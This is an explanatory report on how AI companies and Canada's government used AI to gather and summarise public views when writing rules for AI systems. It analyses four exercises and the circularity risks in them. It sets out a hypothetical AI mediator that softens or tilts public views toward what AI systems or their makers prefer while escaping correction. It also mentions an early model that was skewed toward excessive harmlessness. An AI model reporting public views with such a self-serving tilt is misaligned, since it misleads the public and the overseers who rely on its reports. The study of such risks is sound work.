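# AI-Mediated Deliberation That Sets Rules for AI Systems

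## How public deliberation about AI rules works

Companies that build AI systems, and some governments, ask members of the public how those systems should behave. Increasingly, they use AI to ask the questions, sort and summarise the opinions, and draft rules from them. Developers then train AI models on the rules. Deliberation here means a process in which people consider reasons and other people's views before giving their own on the same question. The mediator is whoever or whatever stands between the participants and the reported result.

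*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology. About 1,000 US adults used a version of Polis, an open-source platform on which people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on the statements of others. For example, on 11 July 2023 an anonymous participant submitted the statement "AI should never control humans". 179 people agreed with it, 6 disagreed and 5 passed.

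Polis divided the voters into two groups by their voting patterns, and the organisers scored each statement by multiplying its level of agreement in one group by its level in the other. The comment scored 0.89, above the cut-off of 0.723. Thirteen seconds after posting it, the same participant added "AI should be controlled and have limits", which scores 0.718 by the same method, just below the cut-off. The organisers had set the cut-off to yield 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing rules.

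Other people had written "The AI should not have the ambition to rule or lead humans" and "AI should not rule human", so staff merged these two with the earlier statement into "The AI should never control, rule or lead humans or try to do so". They then reworded the merged statement for training as principle 7 of 75: "Choose the response that is least likely to control, rule, or lead humans."

The participant would probably recognise the reworded rule, though "never" has become "least likely" and the words about ambition and trying are gone. The participant had written a prohibition, but the training method needed a comparison, so people changed the wording by hand, without a language model.

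### Rule documents and how they enter training

The 75 principles form a rule document, a written statement of how an AI model should behave. Anthropic calls its rule document a constitution, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its own the Model Spec.

The 2023 experiment used a method called Constitutional AI to bring the rules into training. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's post about the project, describes the central step. For each prompt (something a user might type) in the developer's database, a grader model compares two possible answers and picks the one that better fits a given principle. Such a grader is generally called a judge model, a language model that scores or ranks texts. Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job, and one answer orders them to resign today while the other lays out considerations. A grader applying principle 7 would presumably pick the second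 answer. The choices become training data for a preference model, which learns to score answers, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. Because a model makes the comparisons, the wording of each principle has to convey what the participants wanted.

Huang and colleagues tested whether a constitution's wording affects the finished model by training two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's principles and the other using Anthropic's. The public-constitution model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, but the two models did not measurably differ in which political groups they resembled more. Some individual answers also differed. The public's list included "Choose the response that is least scary", and the model trained on it declined to write a scary story about death, while the other model wrote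 one. These are hand-picked examples, and the team had no direct measure of how closely a model followed its principles. The comparison also can't show the effect of principle 7, because Anthropic's own list already favoured answers showing less desire for "any kind of power and control".

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long text that explains the reasons behind them, written primarily for Claude to read. *Claude's Constitution* gives itself "final authority" over the company's vision for the model. Training has changed too. The current model critiques and revises its own responses against the constitution, Fortune (2026) reported. Claude also uses the text to write example conversations and rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train future versions of Claude on the results.

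The Model Spec, by contrast, is written mainly for people, including OpenAI's staff, users and policymakers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a ranking of instructions by authority, a small set of hard rules that no user can override, and a larger set of defaults that users can. The text usually describes behavior up to three months ahead of what the models do. No single method teaches all of it, so a reader cannot trace how a given sentence is used in training, as they can with principle 7.

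### Why developers ask the public, and why they use AI to do it

Writing these documents gives a few employees a great deal of influence. Anthropic gave this as its reason for the 2023 experiment. Its staff had written the constitution, and it wanted to try one drawn from people outside the company. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argues that a technology that changes how large numbers of people work and communicate needs public input into its behaviour.

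OpenAI points out that making a model more intelligent does not settle which trade-offs it should make, because many questions have no answer that everybody accepts as morally correct. Huang and colleagues adopt the philosopher Iason Gabriel's proposal that, if people cannot agree on the true moral theory, developers can look for principles that people widely regard as fair, and can reach them by a procedure that gives no party an arbitrary advantage. People who dislike a rule might then still accept how it was made.

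Governments also want people to accept their decisions. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue for AI-supported deliberation in *Position*, citing research in which citizens accepted even unfavourable decisions more readily when they thought the process was fair and inclusive. Taiwan, Singapore and Finland have adopted Polis nationally for public policy in general.

A company could use public deliberation to claim democratic legitimacy for rules it would have written anyway. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that invoking the public's will carries weight. The developer also makes the final decision. At OpenAI, for example, public feedback has led to many changes in the Model Spec, but a group of staff from across the company approves each update.

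The main argument for using AI in public deliberation is that it saves reading time. Fixed-choice answers are quick to tally, but someone has to read free-text ones. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), who include the team behind Polis, report that a successful Polis conversation took dozens of hours of human analysis, even though the platform already automates the statistics. Government agencies that invite comments on proposed regulations receive huge volumes of often duplicate text and, according to Enríquez and colleagues, struggle to get much useful information from it. According to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. At two minutes an answer, one person would need 2,700 hours to read the replies once, which is well over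 a year of full-time work.

Organisers used to limit costs by keeping the group small or the answers short. A citizens' assembly, in which a sample of the public meets to study an issue and make recommendations, typically has between 50 and 200 members. Polis can include thousands of people, but it limits them to brief statements and votes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* finds that tools of this type may miss the reasoning behind people's views. Language models can process long answers in bulk, and Enríquez and colleagues estimate that the cost of running them falls roughly tenfold a year for work of equal quality. This is a strong economic argument for an AI mediator, but it doesn't show whether the mediator reports people's views accurately.

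### Seven steps at which a mediator can act

A mediator, human or AI, can affect the result at seven points between the decision to consult people and the finished rule. Few processes use AI at all seven. In the 2023 experiment, software did the clustering and people did nearly everything else, so it is a useful record of what the human work involves.

1. Choosing the questions. Organisers normally write the opening question and a few example statements. *Computing Consensus*, an academic critique of Polis, notes that *Computing Consensus* participants comment on a topic the organisers have set.

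The 2023 participants saw the request "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" and 21 starter statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. In pilots without starter statements, people were often confused and went off topic, so some steering seems hard to avoid. The wording of the request also limits what people can discuss. This one invited rules for the chatbot's behaviour but left out the company's own decisions. A language model could write the starter statements instead, which Small and colleagues list as an option for future research.

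2. Interviewing. A human interviewer or facilitator asks people what they mean and follows up. The 2023 experiment had no such step, only a text box. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) argues that language models can hold open-ended conversations with huge numbers of people at once, which no team of interviewers could afford. An interviewer might have asked the author of "AI should never control humans" whether the rule covers software that assigns shifts in a warehouse. The choice of follow-up affects which reasons reach the record.

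3. Filtering comments. Human moderators remove abuse, nonsense, duplicates and irrelevant material. Participants in 2023 submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. Most of the criteria sound uncontroversial until one looks at cases. Moderators rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything, although a reader could also take the statement as a view about what such systems ought to do.

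4. Clustering. An analyst without software would read the comments and sort them into themes, or sort the participants into camps. Polis forms its camps statistically, from votes alone. Language models can sort by meaning. Small and colleagues gave Claude the comments from a 2018 Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in which about 2,000 residents had taken part, and the topics it produced matched what the team expected from its own manual analysis. They did not rigorously test whether the topics stayed stable from one run to the next.

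5. Summarising. In a citizens' assembly, facilitators summarise what they hear during the discussion and again at the end. After a Polis conversation, an analyst writes a report that explains the opinion groups to people who will never look at the votes. Most of those dozens of hours go here, and it is the obvious job to give to a language model.

6. Drafting rules. Somebody has to turn opinions into text that a developer can use. In 2023 three people merged similar statements independently and settled their differences by consensus, and staff then fitted the results to the "Choose the response that…" template. Anthropic considered inserting each public statement into a standard sentence unchanged, which would have involved less editing, but kept to the style of constitution that it knew would work in training.

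7. Checking the draft against the comments. A careful human checker reads both texts side by side, or the organisers ask the participants whether the draft reflects what they said. A judge model can also do the comparison. The stages that Huang and colleagues list run from choosing participants to evaluating the model, with no return to the participants in between. They did publish their data and a table of merged statements, so outsiders can check, and checking turns something up. For the principle about accepting all types of people, the table gives as its sources two comments about asking users for clarification, apparently copied from the neighbouring row. It is probably a clerical slip with no effect on the model, but nobody can trace that principle to its authors from the table.

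### Deliberation, surveys and votes

Enríquez and colleagues regard deliberation as distinctive because people reflect, justify their views to one another and sometimes change their minds. A survey records what each person, questioned separately, thinks at the time, and a vote counts choices to select an outcome, but neither requires anyone to hear an argument.

An ordinary survey records people's views once, but organisers of a public deliberation can record them again after participants have deliberated. Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a Community Forum on generative AI in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered how chatbots should interact with humans. The forum recorded their views before and after deliberation, according to Stanford CDDRL, the university centre that houses the lab.

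Much of what organisers describe as public input contains little deliberation. Anthropic called its 2023 experiment an "online deliberation process". Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all that were available, before adding their own, so they did see other people's opinions. But each opinion was a single sentence without reasons, and participants could respond only by voting or by posting another sentence. Huang and colleagues, who reported the experiment, suggest adding deliberation between participants in future work. The question to 81,000 Claude users was closer to a survey than to deliberation.

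Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions in 2026 with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes might inform the constitution. Reasons clearly matter in these discussions, but the participants are selected experts rather than a sample of the public.

A mediator's account of a deliberation is harder to check than the result of a vote or a fixed-answer survey. Anyone with the ballots can recount a vote, and a second analyst can recompute the survey results. A faithful account of a deliberation also has to convey why people held their views and what persuaded them, which can't be checked by recounting.

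## Four processes in which AI handled public views about AI

Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian government ran four large exercises that collected public views about AI. In the earliest, people did almost all the work of turning those views into rules. In the later three, language models interviewed participants, sorted their answers, proposed rules or supplied text for the final report. Tracing one participant's opinion through to the result is much harder in these three.

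### Collective Constitutional AI, 2023

After the confusion in the pilots, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project limited the experiment that produced principle 7 to people who said they both read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography, though its tools could not track race. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screening would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. This support seems weak, because hearing of ChatGPT is a much lower bar than discussing it with friends or family.

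Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 each. Since 275 statements passed moderation, a typical participant voted on about an eighth of them, and Polis estimated support for each statement from these partial voting records.

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria set in advance. Where it could, it reworded a statement instead of deleting it. For example, it changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

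Huang and colleagues debated whether to remove duplicate statements, and were still unsure afterwards. Duplicates can show that many people care about something, so removing them loses information about the majority's priorities. But Polis doesn't show everyone the same statements, so some people probably repeated an idea only because they hadn't seen it. The team also didn't know how a long, repetitive list would affect training.

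About half the concepts in the resulting constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. One statement was that AI should put the common good above individual rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the two opinion groups to become a principle, so the constitution doesn't show that the disagreement existed.

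Anthropic trained two models for the comparison, both the size of Claude Instant, a smaller commercial model of the time. The first attempts went badly, and one early model replied to "hey" by apologising for its previous harmful responses. The preference model had learned from its training data to reward harmlessness far more than helpfulness, so the team had to reduce the weight of the harmlessness examples.

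Another mistake, which was not corrected, was to train both models on the same database of prompts even though some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. A principle about disability, for example, can affect training only if some prompts produce answers that differ in how they treat disabled people. The experiment may therefore understate what the public's constitution could have changed.

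Apart from the lower bias scores, the two finished models performed similarly. They scored within half a percentage point of each other on a general-knowledge test and a school mathematics test. Human raters also compared each pair of models 500 times. On harmlessness, the standard model rated 22 Elo points higher, which predicts that it would win about 53% of comparisons, calculated as 1 / (1 + 10^(−22/400)).

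The October 2023 announcement reported no significant difference here, while Huang and colleagues describe the gap as only just significant in the 2024 paper. The effect is small either way, and its direction is a little uncertain because the score is called "harmlessness" in the paper's text but "harmfulness" in its table.

The public model's survey answers also resembled those of every US political group slightly less than the standard model's did, by two to three percentage points, probably because the public model more often declined to give a political opinion. It was more forthcoming than the standard model on disputed questions with a factual answer. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained the evidence at length, while the standard model refused to answer.

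When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it reported that it had used this research to add a principle to Claude's constitution encouraging respect for disability rights. Anthropic has since replaced that list of principles with the long text of January 2026.

### OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025

OpenAI asked people about examples instead of rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write their explanations in their own language. They did not have to read the Model Spec. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had selected because the ideal answer might be a matter of opinion.

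For every prompt, participants ranked four completions (possible chatbot answers), all written by models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, supplied one, and OpenAI generated the other three to cover a range of realistic opinions about how to respond. Participants also explained their rankings, scored ready-made criteria and wrote criteria of their own. They could not add a fifth answer, so someone who thought that all four missed the point could say so only in their explanation or their own criteria.

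To compare these preferences with the Model Spec, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model (a language model that works through intermediate steps before answering) instructed to rank the same four completions according to the Spec. When the ranker used GPT-5 Thinking, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

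The 80% figure describes agreement between people and one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI concedes that the Spec leaves a lot open, that a different base model might read it differently, and that the ranker had already learned from data on human preferences. Because of that earlier training, the ranker might have agreed with people often even if it had ignored the Spec and simply predicted which answers they like. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would help show how much of the agreement depends on the Spec.

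OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. The fully automated loop worked like this:

1. A reasoning model examined cases where participants and the ranker disagreed, together with the participants' explanations.
2. It proposed changes to the Spec that might bring the two closer.
3. The Model Spec Ranker tested each proposal by ranking the completions under the changed text.
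4. The loop kept the proposals that increased agreement with the participants' rankings.

Suppose participants preferred an answer that bluntly called horoscopes baseless, but the ranker ranked one that presented astrology neutrally above it. The model might propose a sentence permitting plain criticism of pseudoscience. The proposal would be kept if the ranker then moved the blunt answer up.

OpenAI ran this loop with large batches of conversations, which can reveal broad patterns, and with one conversation at a time, which allows closer attention to subtle problems. The two versions produced largely overlapping proposals, which suggests that batch size doesn't matter much. But every proposal passed through the ranker, so the overlap doesn't show that a different ranker would have kept the same ones.

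The human-first loop began with a person:

1. A researcher considered the participants' preferences as a whole and drafted changes to the Spec.
2. A reasoning model compared the intent of each change with the participants' written explanations, and judged whether they supported it, contradicted it or did not address it.

In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated loop missed. But OpenAI expects the human-first loop to work poorly as the number of participants grows.

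Neither loop could change the Spec by itself. OpenAI staff reviewed the proposals alongside safety policy, planned product changes and risks that don't show up in single conversations, such as mass political persuasion. They also revised the proposals by hand. The higher a rule stood in the Spec's order of authority, the less likely they were to change it. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It said the adopted changes would appear in the next release.

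OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants for approval, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. For example, a participant who prefers an answer containing erotica has not taken a position on children's safety or users' emotional reliance, which OpenAI says were missing from the exercise. OpenAI also acknowledges that an update process with many automated parts may lack legitimacy because people find such parts hard to interpret. It calls the study a first iteration and has published the dataset, so outsiders can repeat the comparison with another ranker.

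### Anthropic Interviewer, December 2025

In its next large exercise, Anthropic let participants talk at length. Over one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to speak with Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to conduct interviews. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people took part, in 70 languages.

Claude asked everyone the same fixed questions and chose follow-ups based on their answers. One of the fixed questions was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Many people first mentioned productivity, then named something else when Claude asked what they hoped productivity would bring them. Some who wanted AI to automate their email turned out to want more time with their families.

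A good human interviewer would ask the same follow-up question, and it may well have revealed what these people cared about. It may also have steered them towards more admirable answers, because few people will say "nothing" when asked what lies behind their wish to work faster.

Claude then classified the transcripts, recording one main wish for each person and every worry it found, an average of 2.3 per person. The most common wish was to do better work by handing routine tasks to AI (19%), followed by personal growth and help with organising life (about 14% each). The most common worries were unreliability (27%), jobs and the economy (22%), and loss of human autonomy (22%).

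These percentages depend on what Claude was asked to classify. The 27% for unreliability comes from answers to one question about how AI might develop in unwelcome ways. When Claude instead searched whole interviews for people who discussed unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, the share was 37%. Neither number is wrong, but readers would get a rather different impression of how much unreliability bothers Claude's users depending on which one is cited.

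Claude also picked representative quotations, and staff checked them for details that might identify the speaker. Anthropic removed the names of competing AI products. In one quotation, published under loss of autonomy, a student in Japan says that "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion". The student seems to have meant Claude's influence in general, but the worry applies equally to an interview that Claude conducts.

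The participants were all active Claude users, and the interview asked about hopes before fears. Anthropic says both facts may have produced a positive slant, but doesn't think they explain everything. For example, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it, and the strength of such links between hopes and fears varied by topic. Anthropic argues that if the order of the questions had produced these links, they should have been about equally strong across topics.

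In its account, Anthropic mentions no change to Claude's constitution or any other rule. The company writes that the interviews inform how it builds Claude and describes further research on users' wellbeing and economic effects. The current constitution came out a month after the interviews and two months before Anthropic published the analysis, so the results had little time to shape that version.

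Some of the answers are relevant to what such a document should contain. About 12% of participants worried that AI is too restricted, for instance by paternalistic filters, and 11% worried that it is too agreeable and encourages delusions. Anthropic has to decide how Claude should handle both problems. The interviews show that both worries are common, but participants were describing their fears, not choosing between rules.

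### Canada's AI strategy consultation, October 2025

Canada's consultation dealt with national policy rather than the behaviour of one company's model. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a federal department, opened it to the public from 1 to 31 October 2025. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* (2026) reports more than 11,300 participants, who gave over 64,600 responses to 26 questions. Most participants (83%) answered as individuals. Of the 1,860 who named a sector, 35% worked in information technology. A government task force of 28 experts also contributed 32 reports.

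Seven of the 26 questions concerned commercialising AI or building up Canadian AI companies, including one about how to make them "own the podium". Three concerned safety and public trust, and three security. Over 150 people and organisations signed an open letter asking for a longer deadline, a more equitable task force and a rewritten survey. The group behind the letter announced a boycott and set up a rival People's Consultation on AI, according to the legal scholar Scassa in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*. Some of the government's sharpest critics therefore probably did not respond, and no method of analysing the responses can recover their views.

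ISED first ran the responses through SimpleSurvey, a Canadian survey tool that detects keywords, topics and sentiment. It then built what it calls a classification pipeline from four language models: Command A from the Canadian company Cohere, GPT-5 nano from OpenAI, Claude Haiku from Anthropic and Gemini Flash from Google. The models cleaned the responses and sorted them into themes and subthemes. ISED processed the expert reports the same way, including those from the theme group that Cohere's chief AI officer belonged to. The published summary includes some of the pipeline's text, paraphrased or word for word.

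According to ISED, human reviewers validated and refined the analyses at several stages and ensured a success rate of at least 90% in sorting responses, but ISED has not explained how it determined success. Outside research experts commented on the method and suggested how the task force reports could help find meaningful minority opinions. If the 90% held for all 64,600 responses, up to 6,460 could be in the wrong category. Random errors on that scale might do little harm to a broad summary, but unusual opinions seem more likely than common ones to fit a fixed set of themes badly, and in that case most of the errors would involve those opinions.

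The political scientist Attard-Frost, in *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, calls the consultation an "untrustworthy mystery box". ISED did not disclose its prompts, classification criteria or human review procedures, or say why it used four models. Respondents could not opt out of having language models process their answers, and ISED did not say whether anyone used those answers to train models. Attard-Frost finds it odd to call this process "Canadian-centred" when three of the four models came from US companies.

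Attard-Frost also objects to the summary's content. It lists calls for robust regulation next to calls for fast adoption and lighter procedures without indicating how many people wanted each, which produces what Attard-Frost describes as a "false consensus". ISED does write that stakeholders were divided between optimism and scepticism, but it doesn't give the size of either camp, and a reader can't work it out from phrases such as "strongly emphasized".

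The Canadian technology news site BetaKit tried to supply the missing numbers. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* started from four themes in the government's summary. Staff used an AI-assisted tool to find common terms, settled on a list of keywords for each theme and then ran a simple script that counted them:

| Theme | Share of entries with a keyword |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | 35% |
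| Ethical harms | 32% |
| Environmental harms | 27% |
| Productivity | 21% |

BetaKit concluded that Canadians are about as concerned about harms as they are excited about economic benefits. The script is easy to check, unlike ISED's pipeline, but it counts words rather than opinions. "Privacy" counts towards ethical harms even in a complaint that privacy law is too strict, and one entry can count towards several themes. Respondents also tend to repeat the words of the question. Words about harm were nearly as common as words about economic benefits, which is notable because more of the questions concerned business growth than safety.

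BetaKit also suggested that the summary overstates interest in productivity, because it lists AI adoption as its second theme. This is less convincing, since the themes follow the order of the questionnaire.

In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Geist (2026) gave the other half of the material, the 32 expert reports, to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the major themes and areas of disagreement. The results were blunter than the government's text. Some experts wanted regulation soon, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. ISED's summary, however, presents trust as a goal on which everyone agrees.

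Geist's prompt asked specifically for disagreement, and a model will tend to find some when told to, so this may explain part of the contrast. But a human reader had a similar impression. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* quotes Jaxson Khan, a former ISED adviser who looked through some of the reports and found that the experts mostly agreed on the diagnosis but not on the remedies. Outsiders cannot tell whether models or officials softened the text, because ISED has not marked which passages came from the pipeline.

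Scassa compared the body of ISED's document with its conclusion, so she didn't need a second summary. In the body, respondents call for "meaningful regulation" and, for generative AI, strict rules with penalties. The conclusion describes a "general consensus" on transparency, accountability and governance, to be achieved through certification, audits and AI literacy. Scassa finds this convenient for a government that was probably already moving in that direction. She slightly overstates the loss, since the conclusion keeps a call for strict liability laws under security, but it does omit the penalties. She also credits ISED for disclosing its use of AI and for promptly publishing the raw responses and the expert reports, without which outsiders could not have made most of these criticisms.

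The strategy, *AI for All*, appeared on 4 June 2026. In ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the minister writes that it reflects the voices of those who took part. Some of its measures match the summary, including new privacy and online safety laws, a certification programme for trustworthy AI and $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The strategy also aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034, although the summary reports that respondents urged caution. These matches can't show that the consultation changed anything, because the government might have planned the same measures without it.

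ISED's later consultation paper, *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, still cites the results as evidence that Canadians worry about privacy, jobs, false information and the environment. The paper also describes an online safety bill that would place obligations on chatbots, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell.

### Who did the work at each step

Across the seven steps at which a mediator can act, people and models divided the work as follows.

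| Step | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's collective alignment | Anthropic Interviewer | Canada's consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing the questions | Staff wrote the request and 21 starter statements | OpenAI selected the prompts; models wrote the four answers | Anthropic set a fixed list | The government set 26 questions |
| 2. Interviewing | None | None; participants filled in rankings and explanations | Claude, with its own follow-up questions | None; online survey |
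| 3. Filtering comments | Collective Intelligence Project staff | None reported | Anthropic removed identifying details and rival product names | Language models cleaned the responses |
| 4. Clustering | Polis, from votes | A reasoning model or a researcher looked for patterns | Claude sorted wishes and worries | Four language models, with human review |
| 5. Summarising | Staff merged similar statements | No separate summary; results went straight into proposals | Claude picked quotations; staff wrote the account | Text from the models, partly paraphrased |
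| 6. Drafting rules | Staff | A reasoning model or a researcher; staff revised the proposals | No rule change named | The government published a national strategy |
| 7. Checking the draft against the comments | Staff published the data; participants did not review the draft | Models tested proposals; participants did not review them | No draft rules to check | Reviewers checked the sorting; outsiders later compared the summary with the published data |

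## What makes such a process circular

In three of these four processes, language models handled public views on questions that affected the models' developers. Critics can fairly call that circular, but the word covers three problems. A process can have any one of them without the other two, and fixing one may not help with the others.

### Training, judging and conflict of interest

Training circularity arises when the results of a mediated deliberation help train the models that mediate later ones. Suppose a model summarises public comments on how chatbots should answer medical questions. The developer writes a rule from the summary, trains its next model on the rule, and has that model summarise the next round of comments. A mistake in the first summary can then affect the second. Part of this loop already exists. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude helps produce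 data that can train its successors.

Judging circularity arises when the same model, or a close relative, both produces a result and checks whether it is faithful. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) measured how misleading this can be in search engines. They took systems from a 2024 research competition that used a language model called Umbrela to grade search results. When they also used Umbrela to reorder each system's results, human assessors rated the results higher, but Umbrela's grades became badly inflated. Umbrela scored twelve systems above 0.95 out of 1, while the assessors scored them only 0.68 to 0.72. Umbrela and the assessors also disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice as often as before the reordering.

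So the model improved the search results, but its ratings of them were unreliable. An AI mediator could likewise write a good summary and then give it a faithfulness score that means little. The inflation might be smaller for a mediator that writes and rates only one summary, because the search systems had sorted their results by the same score that later graded them.

A conflict of interest arises when the outcome binds or affects the mediator or the company that made it. The problem long predates AI. A landlord who chairs a public meeting on rent control has a conflict of interest, and so would an Anthropic employee who merged public comments into rules for Claude.

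Training circularity, judging circularity and conflict of interest can each occur without the other two. If a developer trains its summariser on summaries of past debates about a library's opening hours, and librarians check every summary against the comments, the only problem is training circularity. If a model summarises such a debate and then grades its own summary, and nobody trains on the summary or the grade, the only problem is judging circularity. If the debate is about legal liability for AI, civil servants do the checking and nobody is allowed to train on the result, the only problem is conflict of interest.

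Judging can easily become circular by accident. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a study of automated report grading, warns that a writer and a judge may unintentionally share an underlying model or a similar prompt. The study's grading method withstood a test designed to expose this problem when the method used a different model family and tied its grades to source documents.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that a model's verdict on a model's text is circular however good the models are, because writing and judging are the same kind of act. This argument seems too broad, since human editors use the same kind of judgement as human writers and still catch errors. How many errors the writer and the checker have in common matters more, and researchers can measure that.

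### Five harder cases

A model that summarises a debate on tariffs is usually neutral, since a tariff on cheese, for example, will not change how the model behaves or what its maker earns. But AI companies buy many imported chips, and a tariff on those would cost them money. Conflict of interest therefore comes in degrees and can depend on a single clause of the question, so an organiser can't rule it out just by checking that the topic isn't AI.

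The 2023 experiment that produced principle 7 raises a different difficulty, because no language model did the clustering. *Computing Consensus* reports that Polis still uses none. Nothing in the resulting constitution could change how Polis works. But one principle from the research reached the constitution of Claude 3, and a later Claude conducted the interviews of December 2025. If the principle still had some influence by then, the process meets the definition of training circularity, though only weakly, because quirks can pass from Polis into Claude but not back. The experiment also had a conflict of interest, even without an AI mediator, because Anthropic helped to organise it.

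Suppose Google's Gemini summarised public comments on OpenAI's Model Spec. The rules would not bind Gemini, but Google would still have an interest in them, though it is hard to say whether it would prefer strict or lenient ones. Strict rules might handicap a competitor, or they might become what regulators expect of everyone. The rules could also end up in Gemini's training data. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic's constitution, and discussion of it, will spread into the training data of other companies' models.

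A rival company's model is not a fully independent judge either. Dietz and colleagues find that models from different companies may share some preferences because their training data overlaps. They recommend a majority vote among several models, excluding any model related to the system under test.

Anthropic's current constitution comes close to a model drafting its own rules without public involvement. Anthropic names "several Claude models" among the authors. The models commented on drafts and in many cases wrote first-draft text, although one employee, Amanda Askell, wrote most of the document. Anthropic says future versions may include contributions from "the very model being trained on the document".

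This is a loop of some kind, and the model plainly has a stake in it. But there were no participants, so there can be no tilt, which is a systematic difference in one direction between what participants said and what a mediator reports. It also isn't training circularity as defined here, because that starts from a deliberation. People who object to the process object that nobody asked them, and a more faithful mediator would not fix that.

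Canada's consultation on its AI strategy has the clearest real conflict of interest among these cases. ISED sorted the responses using models from four companies that sell AI. Using four companies' models may cancel out some of the models' individual quirks, but not an interest that all four companies share, such as light regulation. Judging circularity was less of a concern, because people reviewed the sorting. Training circularity would require a model to be trained on the results and later act as a mediator. That could happen through the published summary, but nobody has shown that it did.

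### The argument in five premises

The central worry about AI mediators combines all three problems. It can be set out as five premises:

1. The mediator has discretion. The comments support more than one reasonable report.
2. It uses that discretion with a tilt.
3. On questions about AI, the tilt favours outcomes that AI systems or their makers prefer.
4. Participants and officials do not correct it.
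5. The result shapes later mediators.

If all five are true, rules for AI will move towards what AI systems or their makers favour, while appearing to record what the public wants.

If a hundred people wrote something like the 2023 statement "AI should never control humans", a mediator could report that they want a ban on AI control over people, or that they want people to keep meaningful oversight of AI. The second version would allow software to assign warehouse shifts, as long as a manager could override it. Both reports are defensible, so the mediator has discretion. If it picks the softer version nine times out of ten, it is biased towards softer wording. If it softens complaints about AI but not similar complaints about employers, the bias favours AI. Participants may approve the softer text because it sounds close enough to what they wrote. The developer may then train its next model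 on that text and use the model in the next consultation.

A process can involve discretion even without a language model. *Computing Consensus* quotes the leader of a Dutch civic association that stopped using Polis after one trial. The software had identified a consensus, but he could find no substantive connection between the statements in it.

Each kind of circularity gives a reason to suspect that one of the premises is true, but doesn't prove it. A conflict of interest is a reason to suspect that the tilt favours AI. If the mediator checks its own work, a tilt is more likely to go uncorrected. Training circularity carries a result to later mediators. But a mediator with a stake in the outcome may still report it accurately, as many people with conflicts of interest do.

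If one premise is false and the others are true, part of the argument usually survives:

| False premise | What remains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discretion | Nothing about the mediator, though the organisers' choice of questions can still steer the result |
| 2. Tilt | Individual reports contain errors, but the errors do not add up in one direction |
| 3. Favouring AI | Reports are skewed, but AI's stake in the rules does not explain how |
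| 4. No correction | Drafts are skewed and final rules are not, provided that people keep checking |
| 5. Later mediators | Each set of AI rules is skewed, but the skew does not carry over to the next |

Majority exaggeration, a summary's tendency to overstate the more common view, does not inherently favour AI. It would distort a debate on tariffs just as much, and if most participants wanted strict limits on AI, it would push the rules against AI companies' interests.

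The full argument is also less likely to be true than any one of its premises. Someone who thought each of the five premises was 70% likely, and independent of the others, would give all five together a probability of only 17%. The weaker conclusions need fewer premises. Premises 1, 2 and 4 are enough to conclude that the result is skewed in some way (34%), and adding premise 3 is enough to conclude that it is skewed towards AI (24%). These figures are only illustrative, because the premises are probably not independent, since a company that benefits from a tilt has less reason to correct it.

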